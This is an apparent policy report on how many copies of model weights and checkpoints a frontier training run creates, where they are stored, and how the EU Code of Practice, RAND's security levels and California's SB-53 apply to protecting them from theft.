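To save a checkpoint, each machine copies its own part of the weights and optimizer state from its chips into ordinary memory, then writes that part over the network to storage that all the machines share. In the Solar Open run, each machine wrote about 20 GB per save, and the whole checkpoint came to 1.3 TB. An intruder on one training machine would therefore find less than 2% of the checkpoint waiting to be written to storage. The shared storage is the first place that holds all the files together, so it needs the strongest protection.

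Some of the data also stay in memory. When the Solar Open run restarted, machines sometimes reused files that an earlier session had left there, so they didn't have to fetch them again. A developer that wipes a checkpoint from storage may still have parts of it on the machines that last used it.

While training its first Gemini models, Google kept redundant copies of the model in the machines' memory and recovered from an intact one after each failure. According to *Gemini* (2023), the usual method of saving weights to storage at intervals could not have kept such a large run productive. The largest run spent 97% of its time on useful new steps, up from 85% for Google's previous models.

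In-memory checkpointing stores checkpoints in the machines' memory instead of in files on disk. These copies disappear when the machines lose power, so they won't still be in a forgotten directory a year later. But they are full copies of the newest weights, and an inventory of the storage system would miss them.

A training cluster usually already contains duplicate copies of the weights. Wang lists published configurations in which many groups of chips run the same model side by side on different text. Llama 3 405B was trained on 128 such groups of 128 chips each. In the simplest version, each group has its own full set of weights, but some memory-saving methods divide one set among the groups, so the cluster could have held at most 128 copies this way.

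### Why one save is not enough

The newest checkpoint can have a hidden fault, as Shravan found while growing his 120B model. A developer that kept only that checkpoint would have no good version to go back to.

Hardware can also cause hidden faults of this kind, because chips occasionally return a wrong number without reporting an error, and the training program then mixes that number into the weights. Wang points out that restoring the newest checkpoint may bring the damage back, while restoring a much older one discards good work. His system, SCOUT, repeats parts of the calculation on chips that should give identical results, and certifies a checkpoint once the results match. Recovery uses the latest certified checkpoint, which may not be the newest, so the developer needs to keep at least two, and more if the checks run late.

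How far back a developer must keep checkpoints depends on how quickly it finds such errors. Google expected one to affect its first Gemini run every week or two. On earlier large runs, tracing an error to a machine could take many hours, and the team then had to repeat a large number of possibly corrupt steps. For Gemini 2.5, the program immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and found faulty chips within a few minutes. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption. A developer that finds errors this fast can manage with the last few checkpoints.

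Many training runs keep far more checkpoints than they need to recover from failures. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the developers of K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the open project LLM360, saved 360 checkpoints. The run used 480 chips and had hardware trouble almost every week. The developers mention that checkpoints help with restarts, but restarts need only the newest few, and the rest are useful for research.

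The Solar Open team also seems to have kept most of its checkpoints. Its 523 saves add up to about 680 TB, and the data on the cluster's storage grew by about 510 TB over the same 55 days. If checkpoints account for all that growth, the team still had about three quarters of them at the end. The storage was only 43% full, so the team didn't need to delete checkpoints to free up space.

### Loading checkpoints for tests and later stages

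ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has published a rare count of how often jobs on its AI platform loaded a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of chips from the one that had saved it. Over six months, according to *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), this happened 1,870 times to resume pretraining, 13,080 times to start another stage of training and 19,844 times to run tests.

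Resuming a run made up only about 5% of the total, and testing made up 57%. The count understates recovery because a run that restarts on the same number of chips doesn't have to rearrange its checkpoint. It also covers every text, image and video model on the platform, so we can't tell from it how many copies one frontier run would make. Still, the tests ran on separate machines from the training, and each test temporarily put a working model on those machines.

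In the old way of rearranging a checkpoint, a separate job downloaded it, divided it up differently and uploaded the result as an extra checkpoint that suited only one arrangement of chips. ByteCheckpoint rearranges the pieces while loading, so every job can use the same stored checkpoint. ByteDance made the change to save time and engineering work, but it also leaves fewer copies to protect.

Testing a model can also mean copying its weights to another region. For each version of Composer 2 that Cursor wanted to evaluate, its system reserved chips in a test deployment and copied the checkpoint there from the training cluster, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

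### New weights at every step of reinforcement learning

Pretraining can run for hours without sending the weights anywhere. In RL, the training machines update the weights while other machines run the model on tasks, and those other machines need the new weights before they make more attempts.

Moonshot AI has published checkpoint-engine, a tool that loads new weights into running instances of a model. It updates the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds, according to *checkpoint-engine is a lightweight, decoupling and efficient weight update middleware*, its page on PyPI, a public library of Python software. In one benchmark, 16 instances on 256 chips received new weights in 21.5 seconds. Each instance needs about 1 TB at 8 bits per weight, so the tool delivered 16 full copies of the model in that time.

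Each update overwrites the previous one, so the chips' memory still holds 16 copies however long the RL run lasts, but the number of times a whole model crosses the network keeps growing. In an experiment in *TensorHub* (2026), one training step took about a minute with a model of only 9 billion parameters, which would mean about 1,440 new versions a day.

Developers send the weights by different routes, and some leave more copies behind than others. Early RL systems wrote each version to a shared file system, according to *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report on RL for a trillion-parameter model. Cursor uploaded the weights of Composer 2 to a shared storage bucket at every step. Such a bucket collects one version per step unless someone sets a rule to delete old ones. Checkpoint-engine keeps the weights in the machines' ordinary memory as well as on the chips, so a new instance can fetch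 them from one already running. The system in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) sends weights straight from the training chips to the chips that run the model, without passing through ordinary memory or remote storage. Of these routes, this one leaves the least to steal because only the copies in use remain.

The direct route needs a fast connection between the two sets of chips, but many developers use spare chips wherever they can get them. Cursor generated attempts in the United States and Europe. In the TensorHub experiment, the attempts came from a second data centre, where one group of chips fetched the weights over the slow link and the others copied them from that group. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a system that uses chips from several cloud providers at once. Each additional provider has its own staff and security, and holds a full copy of the newest model.

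Frequent checkpoint transfers weaken the protection a large model gets from its size. RAND (2024) notes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes it easier to notice or prevent someone copying them. But when whole models cross the network many times a day, another terabyte doesn't stand out, so the developer has to watch where the data go as well as how much leaves.

AuroraRL's method could restore some of this defence. Only about 1% of the weights change noticeably in each step, so the system sends only those changes. For a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, that is about 10 GB of new values, plus a list of their positions. A developer that sent only changes between sites could set a low limit on traffic, and a full copy would then stand out. The changes still need protection, because anyone with an earlier full copy could use them to update it.

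### Branches, rollbacks and side experiments

A run can also split when developers go back to an older checkpoint and change the recipe, and the abandoned version of the model usually stays on disk. About 4.5% of the steps in Google's Gemini 2.5 run were repeats or rollbacks made while fixing problems with the model. Marin repeated the whole last phase of its 32B run, which left two finished versions of the model.

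RL produces more of these branches because developers often change the scoring and settings midway. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that supervise an RL run at the Chinese company Meituan. Some changes take effect while training continues, but others, such as new training code, require the agents to stop the run and resume from a complete checkpoint. One coding run lasted 14.7 days and recovered from 11 failures, about one every 32 hours. The system records which checkpoint each version came from and keeps the other attempts as research experience.

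A developer can avoid some of these copies by screening ideas before training, as the agents did in a smaller run. They came up with 131 possible changes and made only 20. They first checked the ideas by reading code and replaying stored attempts, so most of the rejected ones never needed a training run and produced no model to store.

Ordinary experiments probably create the most versions. Ai2 went through five rounds of mid-training data for Olmo 3, and the Marin team made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball. On ByteDance's platform, Wan and colleagues counted 68,621 post-training jobs and 13,727 pretraining jobs in the most popular framework for language models. Every post-training job, including the many small tests, starts from weights that the developer has to store somewhere and normally ends with a new model.

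### Holding a copy and having access

People can use a model without having a copy of it. For example, a tester can send questions to the developer's servers and get answers without receiving the weights. The developer can record the questions and cut off the tester's access. Someone who has the files can use the model however they like, and the developer cannot get it back.

While developing Gemini 2.5, Google let users try a small number of experimental models through its own services, so adding users did not put more copies of the weights outside the company. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro in February 2025 and gave trusted testers an experimental Deep Think model that June. The intruders who got into the Claude Mythos preview seem to have had the same kind of access.

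Access to a model can still help an outsider imitate it. Google trains its smaller Gemini 2.5 models partly to imitate the larger ones, using stored records of the larger model's most likely next tokens. An outsider who collected enough answers could do a cruder version of this, but he would have only an imitation, and the developer could monitor him as he collected the answers.

The same principle applies to a developer's own staff. RAND's report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, argues that most uses of weights don't require freedom to read the whole file. A developer can put the weights behind an interface that returns results but resists copying. This works for most tests, because the researcher only needs a score. Researchers who study a model's internal calculations, or who check whether further training would remove its refusals, need much more than that. The developer can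 build an interface for them too, but that takes time, so it may be tempted to hand over the file instead.

Laguna's developers use the same software to run their models for automated tests, internal use, customers and attempts in reinforcement learning. If these uses also shared one set of machines, no team would have to set up its own copy. But a single break-in could then affect all of them, so the developer would have to use some of the saved effort to protect those machines.

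Unlike a tester, a hosting company has the weights on its machines. Fireworks AI was in this position when it ran the RL attempts for Composer 2, before the breach discussed earlier.

### A worked count for one run

The numbers below are invented, but the rates are similar to those in the published runs. Suppose a developer trains a model for 150 days, 90 on pretraining and 60 on later stages, and saves it every two hours, for a total of 1,800 saves. The developer keeps the newest five for recovery and one from each day permanently. It also runs 20 side experiments, backs up most of its files at a second site, and runs 50 copies of the model on each of two clusters to generate RL attempts. The table counts the sets of weights on the last day.

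| Kind of copy | Rule | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery saves | Newest five | 5 |
| Long-term series | One a day for 150 days | 150 |
| Side experiments | 20 runs, ten saves from each | 200 |
| Backup at a second site | Long-term series and side experiments | 350 |
| Evaluation files | Weights from each save in the long-term series | 150 |
| RL weight files | Newest three versions in shared storage | 3 |
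| Copies in memory | 1 for training, 9 for tests, 100 for RL | 110 |
| Total | | 968 |

The count includes the whole training cluster as one copy, although the cluster might contain many more. It also doesn't account for the difference in value between the newest model and an old experiment.

These 968 copies are in only eight places: the training cluster, the main storage, the backup, the evaluation store, the test servers, the shared storage for RL and the two RL clusters. The next table shows how changing one thing at a time affects the number of copies and the number of places.

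| Single change | Copies | Places |
|---|---|---|
| None | 968 | 8 |
| Save every four hours instead of every two | 968 | 8 |
| Close one of the two RL clusters | 918 | 7 |
| Load tests straight from the main storage | 818 | 7 |
| Keep no backup | 618 | 7 |
| Keep only the last save of each side experiment | 608 | 8 |
| Keep one long-term save a week instead of one a day | 581 | 8 |

Keeping one long-term save a week cuts the count most, because every file in that series also has a backup and an evaluation copy. This ranking depends on the numbers, and with 30 side experiments, deleting their old saves would cut the count most. Saving less often makes no difference, because the recovery files overwrite each other. But if the developer had no rule for deleting files and kept and backed up all 1,800 saves, it would have 4,263 copies, more than four times as many.

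For theft of the best model, the number of places that hold copies matters more than the number of copies. A thief who gets into the main storage wants the newest model, and he can take it whether there are 20 old files beside it or 150. The old files matter if he also wants to learn how the developer trained the model, or if the newest one is too well protected. Closing an RL cluster therefore protects the best model more than the small drop in copies suggests.

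One poorly protected place can account for most of the risk of theft. Suppose seven of the eight places each have a 1% chance of losing a copy in a year and the eighth, perhaps a rented cluster, has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 16%. Removing the weak place would reduce that to about 7%, while making the other seven perfectly secure would reduce it only to 10%. Real attackers look for the weakest place, so the actual risk is probably higher. Money spent on an already strong storage system does little good while a full copy of the same model is on a poorly protected test server.

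### What fewer copies would cost

Limiting the work lost when training fails is a weak reason to keep many checkpoints. Solar Open lost an average of 0.98 hours of training in each of the 23 failures that Lablup studied, or about 22.6 hours in total, which is under 2% of the running time. By Lablup's formula, saving every 45 minutes would have cut the combined time lost to saves and failures from 2.2% to about 1.3%. A developer can save more often without storing anything extra if it overwrites old recovery files. It needs to keep enough of them to return to a save made before any corruption, which probably means hours or days of saves, not months.

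Research suffers more. Without older checkpoints, Marin would have had to redo much of its training before it could repeat its last phase, and Ai2 would have had to do the same before it could test its mid-training data early. Keeping fewer checkpoints would still have helped, at some cost. If a developer keeps one checkpoint a week, the last one before a given moment is three and a half days old on average. On Meta's 16,384 chips, at $2 per chip-hour, repeating three and a half days of training would cost about $2.8 million. That is cheap if it happens once in a run, but it would add up quickly for a team that often goes back to earlier points.

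Deletion also weakens audits, because investigators can only test the versions that still exist. A developer could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each deleted file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The fingerprint would prove that a file presented later was the original, but it can't be used to test a deleted model. A developer might also delete an embarrassing checkpoint and call it a security measure.

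A developer could encrypt the old checkpoints it keeps long term, store them offline and require two people to approve each retrieval. This would preserve the evidence and most of the research value, but delay quick experiments on old versions by a day or so. Removing the optimizer state would save space, but the smaller files would need the same protection.

A developer can delete or secure only the copies it knows about, so it first needs a list of where all the copies are, including backups, files left in the memory of old machines, and copies held by partners. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for such a list.

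## Which copies the EU Code of Practice and other rules cover

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect them adequately against theft, without specifying how. A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives the details. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out security duties that begin long before a model's release. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show it another way.

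### Which attackers a developer must plan for

Each signatory sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must include insiders and an outside group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. RAND proposed five security levels in 2024, and this minimum is close to the third, which should stop criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

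The Code doesn't name states but covers them under "other expected threat actors", so each developer decides whether to plan for them. That choice matters more for checkpoints than for finished models, because a state with a large cluster could make the most use of a copy taken during pretraining. But developers must take their models' expected abilities into account, and a developer that expects its next model to speed up AI research would find it hard to justify leaving states out.

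### Applying the Code to short-lived checkpoints

Appendix 4.2 of the Code covers "unreleased model parameters", which would include the weights in every checkpoint of a run. It sets six objectives and suggests a way to meet each, but developers can use other methods that achieve the same objectives.

The first is accountability for all stored copies, through a secure registry of every device and location that stores weights. In the hypothetical 150-day run described earlier, a registry of places would have eight main entries and hardly ever change. A registry of individual copies would change at least twelve times a day during pretraining, and perhaps every minute during RL. The Code's wording requires only the list of places. But after a break-in, the developer couldn't tell from that list what the intruder could have taken, so the developer also needs a program that automatically records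 each save and deletion.

It is unclear whether the registry must include machines that hold the newest weights only in memory, as Google's machines did during its first Gemini training run. The Code deals with temporary storage under a separate objective, which suggests that the drafters meant the registry to cover machines that store weights as files.

The second objective is to stop people from copying weights to unmanaged devices and to send alerts when it happens. Because RL moves whole models so often, the alert has to depend on a copy's destination, not its size, and the developer has to approve every legitimate destination in advance. Rented clusters and hosting companies are hard to classify because the Code's glossary doesn't define "unmanaged". A developer could count a partner's machines as managed because it has a contract with the partner, even if it can't see who logs in to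 them.

The third is to encrypt weights in storage and in transit. Encryption is fast enough to run in the background. A processor core can encrypt a few gigabytes a second, so the 20 GB that each machine wrote per save in the Solar Open run would take one core about ten seconds. Managing the keys is harder. The Code suggests keeping them on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside a single computer. If that computer fails, its replacement needs the key, so the developer also needs a central system that can release keys to new machines. RAND recommends such a system from its second level upwards.

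Encryption also helps with deletion. If each save has its own key, the developer can destroy that key to make every encrypted copy of the save unreadable, including forgotten backups. Copies that were already decrypted would remain readable.

The fourth objective is that programs decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. This would stop a machine from keeping an unencrypted checkpoint on its own disk to restart faster. The objective sets no time limit, so decrypted weights could stay in memory between sessions, as some files did in the Solar Open run.

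The fifth is to protect weights while a program is using them, through confidential computing where appropriate. In confidential computing, the chip keeps data encrypted outside a sealed area and can prove to an outsider which program is running inside it. RAND's experts agreed that this was the most promising next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for routine use on AI chips. RAND describes a system suited to a finished model, in which the sealed program is fixed in advance and can output the model's answers but never its weights. A training program has to output weights to save checkpoints, and developers often change the program during a run. A sealed version for training would have to output only encrypted checkpoints and accept new code after a review, which is much harder to build.

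The last objective is to keep unauthorised people out of the data centre. This works equally well however many copies the building holds, but it depends on the landlord if the developer rents the building.

The Code also requires developers to check at least every six months which people and programs still need access to the weights through software. That is too slow for a five-month training run, because someone who left the project in the second week could keep access until training had finished.

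### Whether an early checkpoint is exempt

None of these duties applies to a model whose abilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with publicly available weights. The exemption makes sense for finished models, because a thief could download a better one for free. It is much less clear how it applies to a checkpoint that is weak today but that a thief could train into one of the best models in the world.

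One way to read the exemption is to judge each saved copy by what it can do now, and the wording supports this. Under the glossary, comparisons between models for this commitment concern a single model version, and a checkpoint is naturally a version. The rule on Security Goals also mentions "current and expected capabilities", while the exemption mentions only capabilities, so the drafters seem to have left out future ability on purpose.

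The other way is to judge a copy by the training run it belongs to. Developers must protect a model along its "entire model lifecycle" to keep the risks from theft acceptable. Under the preamble, signatories are to interpret the Code in light of its purpose and to consider the future development of models when they identify risks. Elsewhere, the Code requires developers to leave a safety margin for improvements in a model after testing. It would be odd to require that margin but ignore the rest of the training run, which is the most predictable improvement.

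How copies are counted makes a big difference in the invented run. Suppose the model overtakes the best open-weight model on day 100 of 150, soon after post-training begins. If each copy counts separately, the 100 daily saves made before then are exempt, along with their backups and evaluation files, which makes 300 of the 450 copies in the daily series. If the developer uses compute at a steady rate, the last exempt copy is the product of two thirds of the run's compute, and a thief who took it would save two thirds of his own training costs.

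The result of the comparison also depends on how the model is tested. Two days of fine-tuning more than doubled the mathematics score of the 32B Olmo 3 base model. A developer could therefore test a complete frontier base model, find that it does worse than an open model that has been through post-training, and treat it as exempt. The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers, in a full risk assessment, to get at least as much out of a model as a likely misuser could, for example by fine-tuning it first. But the lighter tests required during training don't have to meet this standard.

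A middle position is also possible, because the glossary requires a comparison of one version but doesn't say which. A developer could compare its newest version with the best open model and apply the result to every version. The older checkpoints would then lose their exemption on day 100 along with the newest. This would protect most of the copies during the weeks when they are most valuable.

The wording favours judging each copy separately, but the purpose favours judging the training run as a whole. To be safe, a developer would protect the whole run from the first save. This would cost little extra, because early checkpoints are usually in the same storage as later ones. Developers would be most tempted to judge each copy separately, which is cheaper, for copies outside the main storage, such as those on test servers, in old backups and on rented machines.

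The exemption can also end protection later. If open-weight models stay about four months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, a model and all its checkpoints become exempt a few months after the model is finished. That matches how quickly a stolen copy loses value. Models may be hard to compare, however, because one can be better at mathematics and worse at everything else. The Code has no rule for a checkpoint that outperforms the best open model in a single dangerous subject.

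### Official guidance

The Commission's page on the Code doesn't mention checkpoints or explain the exemption, but it refers to guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. The guidelines count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pretraining run and treat the developer's later work on it as part of the same model. On that view, a checkpoint from the first week already belongs to the model the developer will eventually release. This supports judging the run as a whole, but not conclusively, because the exemption compares versions.

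The lifecycle rule doesn't clearly cover models that never reach a customer. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development work done before a model is placed on the market, so a company could argue that a shelved model or a failed experiment stays outside the law permanently. The Code of Practice calls for signatories to manage risks during development as well. But they only have to send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's security before putting that model on the market. If OpenAI never releases GPT-6.1 Astra, the office may never receive a report on how the company protects it.

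The Code requires a developer to protect a model's weights until it has securely deleted them or they are publicly available for download. The glossary defines neither condition. A strict reading of secure deletion would include every backup and evaluation file, so a developer that had lost track of some copies could not show that its duty had ended. Weights could also become publicly available through a leak, as those of Mistral's Miqu did. Guarding the leaked version would then have little benefit, but later checkpoints that had not leaked would still need protection.

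### RAND's five levels

RAND's security levels are advisory, but the Code refers to them as relevant guidance, and they are more specific than the Code about where copies may be kept.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where weights may be stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Mainly in cloud data centres |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | On servers only, never on laptops |
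| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | In a few centrally managed locations |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | In setups physically separate from the outside world |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | On a fully isolated network, except for production use |

RAND's summary of level 2 calls for centralising all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. However, the detailed version lets researchers make copies on other internal servers that nobody tracks, if those servers meet the same standards and the developer regularly searches for any that don't. The Code's registry is therefore stricter than RAND's level 2, at least for copies that aren't exempt. Researchers lose the ability to make extra copies themselves only at level 3.

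RAND's level 3 requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve full copies of the weights. They could not separately approve each of the roughly 1,440 versions a day that an RL run might produce. However, RAND allows one approval to cover a fixed number of copies, and seems to have had larger decisions in mind, such as equipping a new data centre. An RL cluster that holds 50 copies and overwrites them at every step could probably work with a single approval. Level 3 also bars outside services from accessing the weights, which would rule out the arrangement in which Fireworks ran Composer 2 for Cursor.

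Level 4 would change how developers train by limiting the data that leaves the protected setup each year to a small share of the size of the weights. RAND suggests 5%, which is 50 GB a year for a 1 TB model. Even a system like AuroraRL, which sends only the weights that have changed, would reach that limit after about five steps at 10 GB each. A developer could still run RL at level 4, because a protected setup can be an entire data centre, but it would have to generate all the attempts there. It could not train across several regions, as Cursor did.

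RAND's experts disagreed most sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. At level 3, RAND suggests three limits, depending on what people can do:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with tight limits on how much data comes out.
- 50 may work with the weights directly, on a computer cut off from any network.
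- 20 may make copies.

These numbers would be hard to meet in a research team that studies checkpoints every day. RAND concedes that popular debugging and interpretability software (tools for studying a model's internal calculations) doesn't fit any of its approved methods, because it needs the full weights. Limiting how much data each account can take out makes a larger group less risky. In RAND's example, 50 accounts that can each take out 1 GB a month would need 20 months to steal a 1 TB model together. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, which would cut this to two months. The limit has to apply to each person across all checkpoints, or the amount they could take would grow with every checkpoint saved.

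### California's law and the rescinded export rule

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by staff or outsiders. The law doesn't prescribe any particular protection, so a developer would have to keep a registry, for example, only if its framework promised one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as a set of disclosure and transparency obligations.

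The law applies to developers that have begun training a model and intend to use more than 10^26 operations on it. A company is therefore covered from the first day of the run if it and its affiliates had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. The unfinished model itself may not be covered, because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and model weights as the parameters of a frontier model. Under a literal reading, a checkpoint below the threshold has no model weights in the legal sense. An analysis by the California State Assembly supports this narrow reading, since it lists excluding models below the compute threshold among the changes to the bill.

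Larger training runs pass the 10^26-operation threshold proportionally earlier, and the law covers every checkpoint after that point. A model that will use 5 × 10^26 operations passes it a fifth of the way through training, while one that will use 1.2 × 10^26 passes it only after 83%. The total includes later fine-tuning and RL, as well as the compute of any earlier model the developer built on. The law never covers small experimental models that stay below the threshold.

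California and the EU also have different rules for reporting a theft. California treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that lost a checkpoint would not have to report it before then unless the theft qualified on other grounds. Under the Code, a developer must tell the AI Office within five days of learning of a serious security breach that involves the theft of weights or "associated assets", a phrase that probably covers the optimizer state. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. This would suit a case like that of Fireworks, where the incomplete weights came to light a month after the first notice. The Code's exemption for weaker models applies only to the security duties, so a developer might have to report the theft of a checkpoint that it had no duty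 to protect.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published an export rule that controlled weights more directly. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counted only compute already used, so in a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, a developer could have sent a checkpoint abroad without a licence at 15% of the way through but might have needed one at 25%. The rule left out public weights and closed models weaker than the best open one, so, as with the Code, it was unclear how it applied to copies that are weak only because they are unfinished. It would have affected developers that send weights to foreign clusters for RL, but not thieves, who would ignore the licence requirement. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most companies had to comply.

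### What developers have promised

Developers' own safety policies generally tie security to what a model can do in tests. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend security matched to one of RAND's levels for each dangerous ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches the framework's highest risk category, Critical. That rule protects unreleased checkpoints, but only after a test has shown that the model is dangerous. If a developer tests once a month, it could store up to a month's worth of dangerous checkpoints under weaker protection, and would then have to find them all and move them to more secure storage.

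A limit on outgoing data avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on test results. Anthropic described one in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protection for its most capable model. Such a limit slows the theft of a large model at any stage of training, but it does less for small research models. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 GB at 16 bits per parameter, about a fortieth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so a limit that would delay the theft of the larger model for a year would delay the theft of the smaller one for about nine days.
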